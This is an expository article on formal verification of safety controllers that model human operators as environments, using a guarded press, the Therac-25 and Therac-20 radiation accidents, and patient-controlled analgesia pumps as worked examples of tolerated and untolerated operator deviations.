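# Formal models of controllers with people in the loop: expected behaviour, mistakes and deliberate misuse

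## Controllers, environments and safety properties

A controller is a designed system that determines which actions can happen next in a process. Examples include the software of an infusion pump and the logic that starts and stops a factory press. Engineers who need to be sure that a controller cannot cause a particular harm sometimes prove it mathematically, which is called formal verification. The proof is always about a model. The model has to cover more than the controller, because whether a press crushes a hand depends on both what the worker does and what the press allows.

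Whatever the controller interacts with therefore goes into a second model, the environment. The claim to prove is that controller C and environment E, running together, satisfy a property P, which researchers write C‖E ⊨ P. Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, start from this judgement. Their examples of what E may have to capture are the expected behaviour of a human operator, the reliability of a communication channel and the capabilities of an attacker. (Other researchers write M, for machine, or S, for supervisor, where this notation has C.)

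Past accidents are the main reason for including people in E. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, lists failures in which the interaction between people and automation played an important role, including the crash of American Airlines Flight 965, the Three Mile Island disaster and the deaths of patients treated with the Therac-25 radiation machine. According to Wang and Pinto's *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023), safety analysis traditionally considered operators only as a mitigating factor, as people who might contain a hazard created by the machine. Wang and Pinto want the analysis to include the operator's own failures too, and they expect the human model to be the hardest part to build. Engineers design the machine and can use domain knowledge to model its physical surroundings, but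 an operator's psychology and sociology are difficult to formalise.

### A press with a guard

A very small example is enough to show the machinery. A worker operates a press that has a movable guard. The worker's plan has two states: O, in which the guard is open and the job begins, and G, in which the guard is closed. Three transitions join them:

- (O, close, G): the worker closes the guard.
- (G, start, G): the worker starts the press, as often as the job requires.
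- (G, open, O): the worker opens the guard again.

The worker's plan is a transition system. Formally, a transition system E is a tuple ⟨Q, Act, R, q₀⟩. Q contains the states and Act the actions, and both sets are finite. The transitions make up R ⊆ Q × Act × Q, and E starts in its initial state, q₀. A trace of E is any finite sequence of actions that E can perform from q₀. For example, ⟨close, start, start, open⟩ is a trace of the worker's plan, but ⟨start⟩ is not. The behaviour of E, written beh(E), is the set of all its traces.

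The controller in this example is as permissive as possible. It has one state and allows close, start and open at any time, like a press whose guard is not connected to the motor.

Parallel composition, the ‖ in the formula, joins the two models. Each state of the combined system is a pair, one state from each model. An action that belongs to both models happens only if both can take it, and both then move together. If an action belongs to only one model, that model moves and the other stays in its current state. The press and the worker share all three actions and the press never blocks any of them, so the combined system does exactly what the worker does.

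P is the safety property that nobody starts the press while the guard is physically open. Alpern and Schneider gave the standard account of such properties in *Defining Liveness* (1985). A safety property rules out some "bad thing" that, if it happens, does so at an identifiable point and cannot be repaired later. A finite trace is therefore always enough to prove a violation, so P can be written as another transition system, with an error state that has no way out. For the press, P records whether the guard is open or closed. It begins at "open", *close* takes it to "closed", and *open* takes it back. A *start* at "open" leads to the error state, while a *start* at "closed" changes nothing.

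P tracks the guard itself, whereas O and G mark the worker's place in the plan. P agrees with O and G as long as the worker follows the plan.

A model checker is a program that composes all the models and searches every reachable combined state for the error. If it finds the error, it returns a counterexample, the sequence of actions that led there. Here the models have 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 combined states, and the search reaches only two. Initially, the worker is in O, the guard is open, and the plan allows only *close*, which leads to G with the guard closed. From there, *start* leads back to the same state and *open* leads back to the initial one. The error state is unreachable, so C‖E ⊨ P holds for all of the infinitely many traces.

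This safety proof, however, does not depend on what the controller does. *Finding Environment Guarantees* calls this an environment guarantee, meaning that a component passes its check solely because of the model of its environment. The paper offers a technique for detecting such cases, on the grounds that a wrong environment model is one of the major threats to this kind of analysis.

Zhang, Garlan and Kang (2020), in *A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems*, use the term "normative environment" for an environment like the worker's plan, in which people act only as the designers expect. According to Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2012), in *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking*, a proof against such an environment guarantees safety only for operators who keep to the modelled behaviour, and only if the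 rest of the model represents the real system. Shih, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations*, apply the same condition to every controller whose correctness follows from a model of the equipment, since such a model only approximates the equipment.

### Adding and removing behaviour

To ask what happens when the worker departs from the plan, one adds transitions to it. A deviation d is a set of extra transitions, d ⊆ Q × Act × Q, and the deviated environment is E_d = ⟨Q, Act, R ∪ d, q₀⟩. The controller tolerates d if C‖E_d ⊨ P still holds. (The largest deviations that a controller tolerates make up a set, Δ, which researchers call its robustness.)

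Suppose first that the worker sometimes pushes the guard down a second time to make sure it has latched. The deviation is {(G, close, G)}. It creates new traces, such as ⟨close, close, start⟩, but in all of them the guard is down when the press starts. The search reaches the same two combined states as before, and the press is still safe.

Adding (O, start, O) to the plan allows a start with the guard open, and the model checker then finds the counterexample ⟨start⟩ in one step. The controller never excluded this action, so only the plan had prevented it.

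A third deviation, (G, open, G), is easier to overlook. The worker lifts the guard, perhaps to brush away a scrap of metal, and carries on as if it were still down. The trace ⟨close, open, start⟩ now violates P, because the worker still starts the press only from state G, as planned, but state G no longer guarantees that the guard is down.

All of these deviations add behaviour, although real people also leave things out. Meira-Góes and colleagues consider only additions because deleting transitions cannot introduce a violation of a safety property. Suppose that C‖E ⊨ P and that someone deletes transitions from E. Every trace of the smaller environment is also a trace of E. A violation of P is a finite trace that reaches the error state, and C‖E has no such trace, so C combined with the smaller environment has none either. Adding transitions gives no such assurance, since beh(E) ⊆ beh(E_d)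 and any of the new traces may violate P. It also follows from the deletion argument that a controller which tolerates d tolerates every subset of d.

Omissions can still be harmful. When a worker forgets to close the guard and presses start, the model represents the skipped step as an extra transition, the start in O. Deleting (O, close, G) would instead describe a worker who never gets past O, so the press stays idle. Zhang, Saluja and colleagues, in *Robustification of Behavioral Designs against Environmental Deviations*, also model omission by adding a transition, in their case for a voter who leaves the booth without confirming a vote.

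The argument depends on P being a safety property. Alpern and Schneider contrast safety with liveness, the requirement that something good eventually happens. No finite trace can refute a liveness property, because the good thing might still happen later. One example is the requirement that the worker eventually stamps a part. The plan lets the worker open and close the guard for ever, so the requirement holds only if we assume that a worker who gets endless chances to press start takes one of them. If (G, start, G) is deleted, the requirement fails, but the press remains safe. Removing actions from the controller can have the same effect. Zhang, Saluja and colleagues point out that a redesign that disables every action trivially satisfies a safety property but is useless, so they let designers add progress properties, which require certain actions to remain possible. Their deviations still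 only add behaviour, and they leave removal to future work.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. "The patient receives the prescribed dose" therefore splits into never giving a wrong dose (safety) and eventually giving the right one (liveness). A nurse who is called away and does not come back can violate the liveness property but not the safety property. An analysis that only adds transitions to E and checks only safety will not detect this failure.

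### Where the gap comes from

The real worker can differ from the normative one for three reasons. The worker may make a mistake, such as forgetting the guard. The worker may depart from the plan on purpose, whether to save time or to do harm. Or the worker may be doing the job in the ordinary way, but the designers were wrong about what that is.

For the press, each of these can produce the same transition, (O, start, O), and the model checker returns the same counterexample whatever the motive. Some researchers also leave motive out of their definitions. In *Modeling Human Errors in Security Protocols*, Basin, Radomirović and Schmid (2016) count any deviation from the role that the protocol assigns to a person as human error, and expressly ignore the person's intentions and reasons.

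A person's motive for departing from expected behaviour affects which transitions to add to the model. A mistake may be a single wrong step, whereas someone deliberately misusing the system can combine several departures and choose when to make them. If the designers misjudged normal practice, what they treat as a deviation happens every day, and the proof assumes behaviour that real workers do not follow.

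Industrial guards are a good place to see how hard the three are to tell apart. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, surveyed about 1,000 occupational safety experts in Germany and investigated about 200 machines. A notice on the website of DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance, gives the experts' estimate: people had tampered with the protective devices on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines, permanently or for a time, often to simplify or speed up the work. (KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) gives 37% as the share of protective devices, which is a different quantity. The figure is best read as a sign that bypassing is common.)

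People sometimes disable a guard to work faster. KANBrief traces much of this to machines that offer no safe way to carry out setup, adjustment or troubleshooting, and Hofmann (2022), in *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, attributes most cases to protective concepts that do not fit how people operate the machine. If that is right, much of what looks like deliberate misuse is the designers' error. For example, if a press can only be set up with its guard open, E should have included that work from the beginning.

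### Assuming nothing about the person

An alternative is to drop the worker's plan and check the controller against a person who may do anything. *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification* (Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer) describes this as the default way to check a software component on its own. Its "most general environment" can invoke any action of the interface in any order, and can refuse any service the component needs.

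A controller that passes this test does not rely on any assumption about the order of people's actions. For example, if the press has an interlock, a mechanism that here blocks start until the guard is closed, P holds for every worker whose only actions are close, start and open. This result does not cover a worker who bridges the guard switch, as many evidently do, because that is a fourth action that the model does not contain. The deviations of Meira-Góes and colleagues have the same limit, since they use only the model's existing states and actions. Zhang, Saluja and colleagues also allow new ones.

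Many useful devices inevitably fail the test. Bolton and colleagues observe that an aircraft pilot can always cause a crash, but nobody concludes that the controls are defective. Security protocols have a similar limitation. Basin and colleagues model an "untrained human" who may follow any instruction, including an attacker's. No protocol can keep secret what such a person knows, since the attacker need only ask. The researchers compared six phone-based protocols for authenticating a person to a server, assuming that the attacker controls the person's computer. With an untrained human, only Phoolproof could still guarantee that a message really came from that person, though three of the others still established that the right person was taking part. A bank that required every security property to hold even for untrained humans would have to reject protocols that work well for customers who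 check what is on the screen.

The designer also learns little from a failed test. Bolton and colleagues note that the counterexample may be a sequence no operator would ever perform, and that it gives little insight into what the operator was trying to do. Zhang, Garlan and Kang add that after a redesign meant to fix one mistake, the unrestricted check may return a different counterexample, so the designer still does not know whether the old mistake has become harmless.

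Giannakopoulou and colleagues consider the unrestricted check "overly pessimistic" and replace its yes or no with three possible answers: the component satisfies the property in every environment, violates it in every environment, or satisfies it in exactly those environments that meet an assumption, which their algorithm generates. For the press without an interlock, the generated assumption would be P itself (never start with the guard open), because the controller blocks nothing and the worker must meet the entire safety requirement.

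## Two medical devices that are safe only for the expected user

The press with the guard is an invented example, but researchers have found the same dependence on the user in models of two real medical devices. One is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. The other is the patient-controlled analgesia (PCA) pump, which gives a dose of pain medicine when the patient presses a button. Both devices pass the safety check when people operate them as expected, but fail it when somebody corrects a typing error on the Therac-25 or unplugs the pump.

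### The Therac-25 as a model

The Therac-25 treated shallow tissue with an electron beam and deeper tissue with X-rays, which it produced by firing the electrons at a target. *Medical Devices*, a book appendix based on the main investigation of the accidents, explains why combining the two modes in one machine was risky. X-ray mode needed about 100 times the beam current of electron mode, because a cone-shaped filter called the flattener evened out the X-ray beam and absorbed much of it. A turntable moved the flattener into the beam for X-rays and out of it for electrons. If the machine produced the X-ray current while the flattener was out of the beam, the patient would receive a huge dose.

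Zhang and colleagues model the machine as three transition systems running in parallel:

- The interface follows the operator's keystrokes. It starts in Editing. X or E selects a mode and leads to ConfirmXray or ConfirmEbeam. Enter leads on to FireXray or FireEbeam, and B fires the beam and leads to BeamDelivered. The Up key goes back.
- The beam setter holds the current mode. The operator's first choice puts it directly into XrayMode or EbeamMode. If the operator then changes the choice, the beam setter enters an intermediate state, SwitchToEbeam or SwitchToXray, and stays there until an internal action called Set completes the switch.
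- The spreader, which is their name for the flattener, moves into place on X and out of place on E.

The safety property is G(BeamDelivered ∧ OutOfPlace ⇒ EbeamMode). G means "at every moment", so the beam setter must be in electron mode whenever the machine delivers a beam with the spreader out of place.

The expected operator presses X or E to choose the mode, Enter to confirm it and B to fire. Only two runs are possible, and both are safe: the spreader is in place after X, and although it is out of place after E, the beam setter is then in EbeamMode, as the property requires. The model checker therefore reports that the property holds. This operator never changes a choice, so the search reaches neither switching state.

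Zhang and colleagues then drop the operator's plan and check the machine alone. They discuss a counterexample in which the operator selects X-rays by accident, goes back and selects electrons instead: ⟨X, Up, E, Enter, B⟩. The three components go through these states:

| Key pressed | Interface | Beam setter | Spreader |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | ConfirmXray | XrayMode | in place |
| Up | Editing | XrayMode | in place |
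| E | ConfirmEbeam | SwitchToEbeam | out of place |
| Enter | FireEbeam | SwitchToEbeam | out of place |
| B | BeamDelivered | SwitchToEbeam | out of place |

The state in the last row violates the property. The operator has asked for electrons and the spreader has moved out of the way, but the beam setter is still switching out of X-ray mode, so the patient receives the X-ray beam with nothing to weaken it.

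The failure occurred because the operator pressed B before the beam setter performed Set. The beam setter can perform Set at any time after E, and the treatment is safe if Set comes before B, but the interface doesn't make the operator wait. The model has no clock, so the model checker can determine whether B can come before Set, but not how often a real operator would be that quick.

The operator's plan needs only one extra transition to allow this trace. If its states are SelectMode, ConfirmMode, FireBeam and TaskComplete, the deviation is {(ConfirmMode, Up, SelectMode)}. After going back, the operator follows the intended plan from the beginning.

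Zhang and colleagues redesigned the interface so that the operator can press B only after Set. When they compared the two designs, they found three kinds of operator deviation that only the redesign tolerates, including the correction from X-rays to electrons. They found none that only the original tolerates, so the redesign is strictly more robust.

### What happened at Tyler

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes two accidents at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler that followed this pattern. On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-rays when the patient was due to have electrons, a common mistake because most treatments used X-rays. She pressed the cursor-up key, corrected the entry, pressed Return several times to keep the other values, saw the message "beam ready" and pressed B. Later simulations indicated that the patient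 received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, instead of the prescribed 180. The patient died five months later. On 11 April, the same operator made and corrected the same mistake with another patient, who died three weeks later.

In both accidents, then, the operator changed the mode from X-ray to electron, as in the trace of Zhang and colleagues. In the Therac-25 model of Meira-Góes and colleagues, by contrast, the dangerous operator selects electrons, goes back, changes to X-rays and fires before the turntable has brought the flattener into place. They write that this bug caused the real overdoses, but the investigation does not support that for the accidents at Tyler.

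The way the software divided the work caused those accidents. According to Leveson and Turner, one routine used the operator's entry to position the turntable. Another used it to look up the beam's operating parameters, then spent about 8 seconds setting the machine's bending magnets. It was supposed to check for edits during that time, but the software cleared the flag that turned on this check too early, after the first of several short delays. Within those 8 seconds, an operator could type the mode, go to the command line at the bottom of the screen, move back up to correct the mode and return to the command line. The turntable then moved to the position for electrons, while the beam kept its parameters for X-rays.

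An edit in the other direction, from electrons to X-rays, should have had a much milder effect. If the same fault had occurred, the machine would have kept the weak electron current and put the flattener in front of it, which suggests too little radiation. The scenario of Meira-Góes and colleagues is a reasonable hazard to look for in a machine with two modes and a slow turntable, but it is not the one that killed the patients in Tyler.

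The model of Zhang and colleagues correctly links the danger to the operator's speed, but it simplifies the timing. In their model the danger ends once Set occurs, so an operator who pauses before pressing B is safe. On Leveson and Turner's account, a pause at that point would not have helped in Tyler, because the danger came from how fast the operator edited the parameters. The routine that had missed the edit did not run again, so the parameters would still have been wrong a minute later. Making B wait for Set would have protected the patients only if Set occurred only when the beam and the turntable agreed, and Leveson and Turner found no sign of such a check in the software.

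The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), repaired the fault differently. It moved the instruction that cleared the flag, so that the software checked for edits until all the magnets were set. The original software also recorded only that the cursor had been on the command line at some point, so it could end data entry in the middle of an edit. AECL added a variable to record that the cursor was away from that line.

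The 8-second window made the fault hard to find by testing. After the first accident, two AECL engineers ran the machine for a day and could not reproduce the operator's error message. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked through the sequence with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. Leveson and Turner report that even he needed practice before he could type fast enough to produce the error at will. The next day, an AECL engineer could not produce it until Hager told him to hurry. A model checker has an advantage here because it tries every order of events, including those that require an unusually fast typist.

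Correcting the mode may not have been a deviation at all. The machine had a cursor-up key, and operators used it for this purpose. *Medical Devices* also records that operators had complained about slow data entry, so before installing the first unit AECL let them copy existing values with a quick series of carriage returns instead of retyping them. The typing slip was an error, but a skilled operator made the quick correction every time. The expected operator in both formal models never goes back to correct anything. For these accidents, the models therefore differed from the real operators mostly because they were wrong about normal practice.

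### The Therac-20

AECL's earlier Therac-20 also offered both X-rays and electrons, and it had no comparable record of injuries. Meira-Góes and colleagues use the Therac-20 to show that two controllers can pass the same check and still differ in safety.

The Therac-25 model consists of a terminal, a beam and a turntable. The expected nurse types "x" or "e", presses Enter, waits for "beam ready" and presses "b". The property G(XFIRED → FLATMODE) requires the turntable to be in the flattener position whenever the machine has just fired an X-ray beam. The Therac-20 model differs in the beam, which has hardware interlocks represented by an additional state, "switching mode". The beam moves from this state to X-ray mode only after the flattener has rotated into place, and the nurse cannot fire in the meantime.

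Both machines satisfy the property with the expected nurse. Meira-Góes and colleagues then computed which deviations each machine tolerates, assuming the nurse fires the beam at most once. Both tolerate a nurse who presses Enter or Up repeatedly after choosing a mode. Only the Therac-20 tolerates a nurse who types "e", optionally presses Enter, presses Up and then types "x".

Each machine has four such maximal deviations. The largest contains 26 transitions for the Therac-20 and 21 for the Therac-25. Meira-Góes and colleagues call the Therac-20 strictly more robust because every deviation that the Therac-25 tolerates is contained in one that the Therac-20 tolerates, and the reverse is not true. Comparing sizes alone would not show this, since a larger set need not contain a smaller one.

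They then repaired the Therac-25 without adding hardware. In the new version, the terminal ignores all keystrokes from the moment it issues "beam ready" until the turntable has rotated into place. The repaired model tolerates exactly the same deviations as the Therac-20.

The real Therac-20 had the same software fault as the Therac-25. Leveson and Turner report that Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, discovered this after the accidents at Tyler. His centre trained students on a Therac-20, and whenever a new class arrived, fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week. The students made many kinds of mistakes and edited their entries in unusual ways. Borger found that certain editing sequences blew the fuses, and he traced this to the Therac-25 bug. Independent protective circuits kept the Therac-20's beam from turning on, so the fault only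 caused inconvenience.

This supports the central claim of the formal comparison, that the interlocks accounted for the difference in safety between the two machines. It also shows how a machine's tolerance of a fault can conceal it. Borger's centre had seen the blown fuses since it acquired the Therac-20, but nobody had connected them with software. AECL had meanwhile reused some Therac-20 routines in the Therac-25, which relied largely on software for protection. Years of use without injuries were good evidence that the Therac-20 was safe as a whole, but not that those routines were safe by themselves.

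### What the Therac models omit

Both models deal with only one of the Therac-25's faults. In January 1987 a patient at Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86, although nobody had edited the mode. Before the treatment, the operator had turned the turntable to a third position, in which a mirror and a light show where the beam will fall. He then gave the "set" command, which should have returned the turntable to its treatment position.

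Leveson and Turner explain why the software did not detect that the turntable was in the wrong position. While preparing a treatment, the software repeatedly added 1 to a counter, and it checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter was a single byte, which can hold no number above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator happened to give the command on one of those passes, and the machine fired at full energy with the mirror in the beam's path.

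Neither formal model includes the mirror position or the counter. Adding transitions to the operator's plan would not have revealed this accident either, because the operator followed the normal procedure. The mistake would be in the model of the controller, and the tolerated deviations do not cover errors there. Leveson and Turner could not determine which software errors, if any, caused the Kennestone accident, the Hamilton accident or the earlier Yakima accident.

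The models also end when the beam fires, but the first accident at Tyler continued after that. The console displayed "Malfunction 54", which a sheet on the machine explained only as a "dose input 2" error, and indicated that the patient had received far too little radiation. The machine classed the problem as a "treatment pause", so the operator could resume by pressing P. She did so, as she usually did when the machine stopped, and the beam hit the patient again as he was getting up from the table. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

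Pressing P was an understandable reaction. *Medical Devices* quotes an operator who testified that such stops were not unusual, and a therapist at another clinic counted an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The machine allowed up to five resumptions before it required a full reset. The analysis by Meira-Góes and colleagues cannot include any of this, because its constraint excludes every operator who fires more than once. This keeps the comparison between the two machines manageable but leaves out the second overdose.

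AECL's handling of earlier incidents also mattered. In February 1986, it told the hospital in Yakima that neither a malfunction nor an operator's error could have caused a patient's injury there. After the first accident at Tyler, an AECL engineer reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient, and according to the hospital's physicist, AECL staff told him that they knew of no overexposures. Leveson and Turner find the staff's statement odd, since AECL knew of at least the Hamilton accident, which had happened seven months earlier. The Tyler hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April, four days before the second accident.

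AECL first tried to make real operators behave like the expected one. On 15 April it wrote to users, telling them to stop using the cursor-up key, remove the key cap and fix the switch contacts open with electrical tape. Anyone who made a mistake then had to reset the machine and enter the whole prescription again. In the model, this removes the operator's Up action and leaves the controller unchanged. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the hazard and gave no reason for disabling the key. Users who did not know why the key was dangerous had little reason to put up with the inconvenience.

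The FDA later went further and asked for a hardware interlock on the turntable. One of its directors wrote in February 1987 that AECL's planned corrections could reasonably be expected to fix the fault found at Tyler, but that he could not say the same about the safety of the whole system. His doubt is a serious objection to treating the repaired Therac-25 as the equal of the Therac-20. The two machines tolerate the same deviations if the software works as modelled, but a hardware interlock still works if the software contains a fault that nobody has modelled, as the blown fuses in Chicago showed. AECL's revised plan therefore included a device to monitor the turntable independently and a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse.

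### An infusion pump that must stay plugged in

A PCA pump lets patients request doses of pain medicine after an operation, within limits set by a nurse, who programs the volume of each dose and the minimum and maximum dose rates. The pump has batteries in case someone unplugs it. If the batteries also run out, it can no longer monitor how much medicine it gives or how often, and the patient may receive an overdose. Meira-Góes and colleagues therefore check that the pump never administers medicine after a power failure.

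Their expected nurse works in three steps:

1. Plug in the pump and turn it on.
2. Program the dose and administer the treatment.
3. Turn off the pump and unplug it.

The nurse always begins with step 1 and ends with step 3, and may repeat step 2 or leave it out. The pump satisfies the property for this nurse because nobody in the workflow unplugs the pump during step 2, so the power failure that the property is about cannot occur while a treatment is running.

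Meira-Góes and colleagues then asked which deviations the pump tolerates, allowing only actions that its interface permits. They found a single maximal deviation, which contains 15 transitions involving four actions. In three of these actions, the nurse changes settings before administering the treatment, and in the fourth, the nurse switches the pump off after programming the dose but without completing the treatment. The pump tolerates no deviation in which somebody unplugs it unexpectedly.

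Switching off early may leave the patient without pain relief, but it does not violate the safety property. Unplugging can violate it, because the power may then fail during a treatment. The batteries delay that failure, but the model has no measure of time, so the analysis cannot distinguish between a pump that somebody plugs back in after a minute and one that runs on battery all night, a difference that would matter a great deal to a hospital. The analysis identifies the weakness but does not estimate how likely it is to cause harm.

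The pump model comes from earlier work by Matthew Bolton and Ellen Bass, who had also tried to verify a real PCA pump. Their first model, with an unconstrained user, was too large for the model checker, so they replaced that user with a task model of someone programming the pump normally. Checking a device against an unconstrained user can therefore be impractical as well as overly pessimistic.

### The patient as part of the safety system

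The workflow of Meira-Góes and colleagues describes a nurse, but the patient also plays an important part in keeping the pump safe. *Risk factors for morphine-associated sedation in intravenous patient-controlled analgesia for postoperative pain* describes the method as a negative-feedback loop, in which patients press the button when they are in pain and stop when the drug relieves it. The German study *Safety and monitoring of patient-controlled intravenous analgesia* argues that this loop also lowers the risk of severe respiratory depression (dangerously weak breathing), because a patient who has had too much opioid becomes drowsy and requests fewer doses. The pump also refuses further requests for a set time after each dose and enforces a maximum total dose over longer periods.

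The argument assumes that the patient can operate the device. According to *Patient-Controlled Analgesia in ICU*, patients must understand the method and be able to press the button independently before treatment starts, which rules out people with delirium or dementia. The argument also assumes that nobody else presses the button.

A small transition system makes this second assumption explicit. Let the patient have two states, A for alert and S for sedated:

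- (A, press, A): an alert patient requests a dose.
- (A, sedate, S): the drug makes the patient drowsy.
- (S, wake, A): the drug wears off.

Suppose the property forbids the pump from giving a dose while the patient is in S, and the pump grants every request once the waiting time is over. The property then holds only because the model has no *press* in S. If a relative presses the button for the sleeping patient, the deviation is (S, press, S), and the trace ⟨press, sedate, press⟩ violates the property if the second press comes after the waiting time. An ordinary pump cannot distinguish the relative's press from the patient's, because the button sends the same signal whoever pushes it.

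Clinicians call this "PCA by proxy". *Clinical Update on Patient-Controlled Analgesia for Acute Postoperative Pain* describes it as unauthorised doses given by family, friends or hospital staff, and cites an analysis of 6,069 recorded PCA errors. Of these, 460 led to harm or death. PCA by proxy accounted for 12 of the 460 (less than 3%), including one death after a nurse pressed the button. The risk to a patient cannot be calculated from these figures because the database counts errors, not treatments. It also leaves out any presses by relatives that nobody recorded.

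The relative usually means no harm. A person who sees somebody in pain, or expects the pain to return, may regard pressing the button as ordinary care. The pump's time limits still prevent the relative from delivering one dose after another, but the relative removes the protection that comes from the patient falling asleep.

Many children are too young or too disabled to press the button, so some hospitals authorise a nurse or parent to press it as their proxy. *The Society for Pediatric Anesthesia recommendations for the use of opioids* describes a retrospective review of 10,079 children treated this way, whose average age was 4. There were 39 serious events, about one per 260 children, that required resuscitation and naloxone, a drug that reverses the effects of opioids. A third of these events were in infants under three months old. None of the children died.

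In a smaller study that the recommendations also cite, 212 children received doses from a nurse or parent over one year, and 4% had minor adverse events. All the participants had extensive standardised training, so these results do not show that an untrained visitor can safely press the button for an adult. A trained proxy can look at the child before deciding on a dose, so the decision still depends on the patient's condition, but someone else has to notice it. In a formal model, this would be a different normative environment, which assumes that the proxy does not press the button when the child is too drowsy.

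The feedback loop can fail even without a proxy. Ahmad, Riley and Sieunarine (2007), in *PCA-induced respiratory depression simulating stroke following endoluminal repair of abdominal aortic aneurysm*, describe a 78-year-old woman who gave herself 600 micrograms of fentanyl, a strong opioid, in the 16 hours after an operation. The next morning she was so drowsy that staff first suspected a stroke. Her breathing was severely depressed, although the report mentions no one else pressing the button. In the small model above, every press occurs in A and the property holds, yet the patient comes to harm. This is because the model assumes that the danger stops growing once the patient is sedated, but doses she requested while awake can keep acting after she falls asleep.

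Hospitals mostly try to preserve the assumption by telling people about it. *Safety of Patient-Controlled Analgesia After Surgery in Children And Adolescents* calls for training and for bedside signs saying that only the patient should press the button. It also mentions that someone may confuse the button with the nurse bell. The patient then gets fewer doses than intended and remains in pain, but this error does not violate a rule against overdosing. Another suggestion is to give a continuous background infusion, so that relatives have less reason to intervene. Studies in adults found that this increases the risk of respiratory depression, as expected, because the infusion continues even when the patient is not awake.

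A technical alternative is to let the pump respond to the patient's condition. *A Development and Assurance Process for Medical Application Platform Apps* (Procter, 2016) uses as its running example an interlock that connects a PCA pump to patient monitors and stops the drug at signs of respiratory distress. The interlock would not need to identify who pressed the button, but it would depend on correct readings from the monitors and on staff connecting them to the right patient.

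## Modelling an operator's task and generating errors from it

Researchers wrote the expected operators in the models above by hand, as small transition systems. Human factors engineers often have a more detailed description of the same behaviour, called a task model, which they produce by studying a job and breaking it into goals and steps (task analysis). Matthew Bolton and co-authors have built tools that translate a task model into a transition system and then add errors to it automatically. These errors form a deviation d, but the analyst does not have to think of each one.

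### The Enhanced Operator Function Model

*A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior* (Bolton, 2017) describes the Enhanced Operator Function Model (EOFM), the language these tools use. An EOFM task is a tree whose top node is an activity with a goal, such as brewing a cup of coffee. Activities divide into smaller activities and finally into actions, such as pressing a button. An action can also be mental, storing a value that the person is supposed to remember.

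Each activity can have three conditions. The precondition must be true before the person starts the activity, the repeat condition must be true before the person repeats it, and the completion condition is true once the goal has been reached. An operator determines how the parts of an activity fit together. With *ord*, the person does all the parts in the listed order, and with *xor*, exactly one of them. *And* requires all the parts, *or* requires at least one, and *optor* allows any number, including none. Each of these three has one version in which the parts may overlap and another in which they may not. *Sync* makes several actions happen at the same moment.

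Bolton and Bass, in *Evaluating Human-automation Interaction Using Task Analytic Behavior Models*, model a nurse who programs a PCA pump. One part of the job, slightly simplified here, is to enter the minimum delay between doses:

- SetDelay is the whole activity. Its precondition is that the screen asks for the delay, and its completion condition is that the screen has moved on. It consists of ChangeValue and Accept, in that order (*ord*).
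- ChangeValue contains one action, Up, which changes the number on the screen. Its precondition and its repeat condition are both that the number differs from the prescription. Its completion condition is that they match.
- Accept contains one action, Enter, and has no conditions.

At any time, each activity and action is in one of three states: Ready, Executing or Done. Two further conditions follow from the shape of the tree. The start condition says that it is this activity's turn, meaning that its parent is executing and, under *ord*, that the previous part is done. The end condition says that none of its parts is still executing and that enough of them are done to satisfy the operator. An activity then changes state by four rules:

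- Ready → Executing, if the start condition and precondition are true and the completion condition is false.
- Ready → Done, if the start condition and completion condition are true.
- Executing → Executing, if the end condition and repeat condition are true and the completion condition is false. All its parts return to Ready.
- Executing → Done, if the end condition and completion condition are true.

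Actions follow simpler rules that use only the start and end conditions. When the top activity is done, the whole tree returns to Ready. An activity without a completion condition, like Accept, finishes as soon as its end condition is true.

Suppose the number on the screen is wrong and two presses of Up will correct it. The task then runs as follows:

| Event | SetDelay | ChangeValue | Accept | Delay on screen |
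|---|---|---|---|---|
| The delay screen appears | Ready | Ready | Ready | wrong |
| The nurse begins | Executing | Executing | Ready | wrong |
| Up | Executing | Executing (repeats) | Ready | wrong |
| Up | Executing | Done | Ready | right |
| Enter | Done | Done | Done | accepted |

The trace is ⟨Up, Up, Enter⟩. If the number had been right from the start, ChangeValue would have gone directly from Ready to Done and the trace would have been ⟨Enter⟩. Pressing Enter first is therefore correct or an error depending on what the screen shows, and a fixed list of steps could not express this.

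A translator turns the tree into input for a model checker. The analyst writes the models of the device and its interface separately, along with the safety property.

### Changing the actions

The psychologist Erik Hollnagel classified errors by what an observer would see, which he called their phenotypes. The simplest ones concern a single action. A person can omit an action, repeat it, jump to a later one, return to an earlier one, or do something that is not in the plan (an intrusion). Four others concern timing, such as starting too early.

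In 2012, Bolton and colleagues automated the generation of the phenotypes that do not involve timing. Their translator replaces every action in the tree with a small structure that lets the operator perform the correct action, do nothing, repeat the correct action, or perform any other action in the model. Extra actions can come before, after or instead of the correct one. A counter records the errors, and the model allows no more once they reach a maximum set by the analyst. Without this limit, the operator could perform any actions in any order, and the task model would serve no purpose.

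A single error of this kind has different effects at different points in the pump task. If the nurse leaves out a press of Up or adds an extra one during ChangeValue, the number is wrong, so ChangeValue repeats and she corrects it. But if she accidentally presses Up after finishing ChangeValue and just before pressing Enter, the pump accepts a wrong delay, with the trace ⟨Up, Up, Up, Enter⟩.

Bolton and colleagues applied the method to a radiation machine based loosely on the Therac-25. The model satisfied the safety property with no errors, but with one error allowed, the model checker found a violation involving the quick correction from X to E that Zhang and colleagues also discuss.

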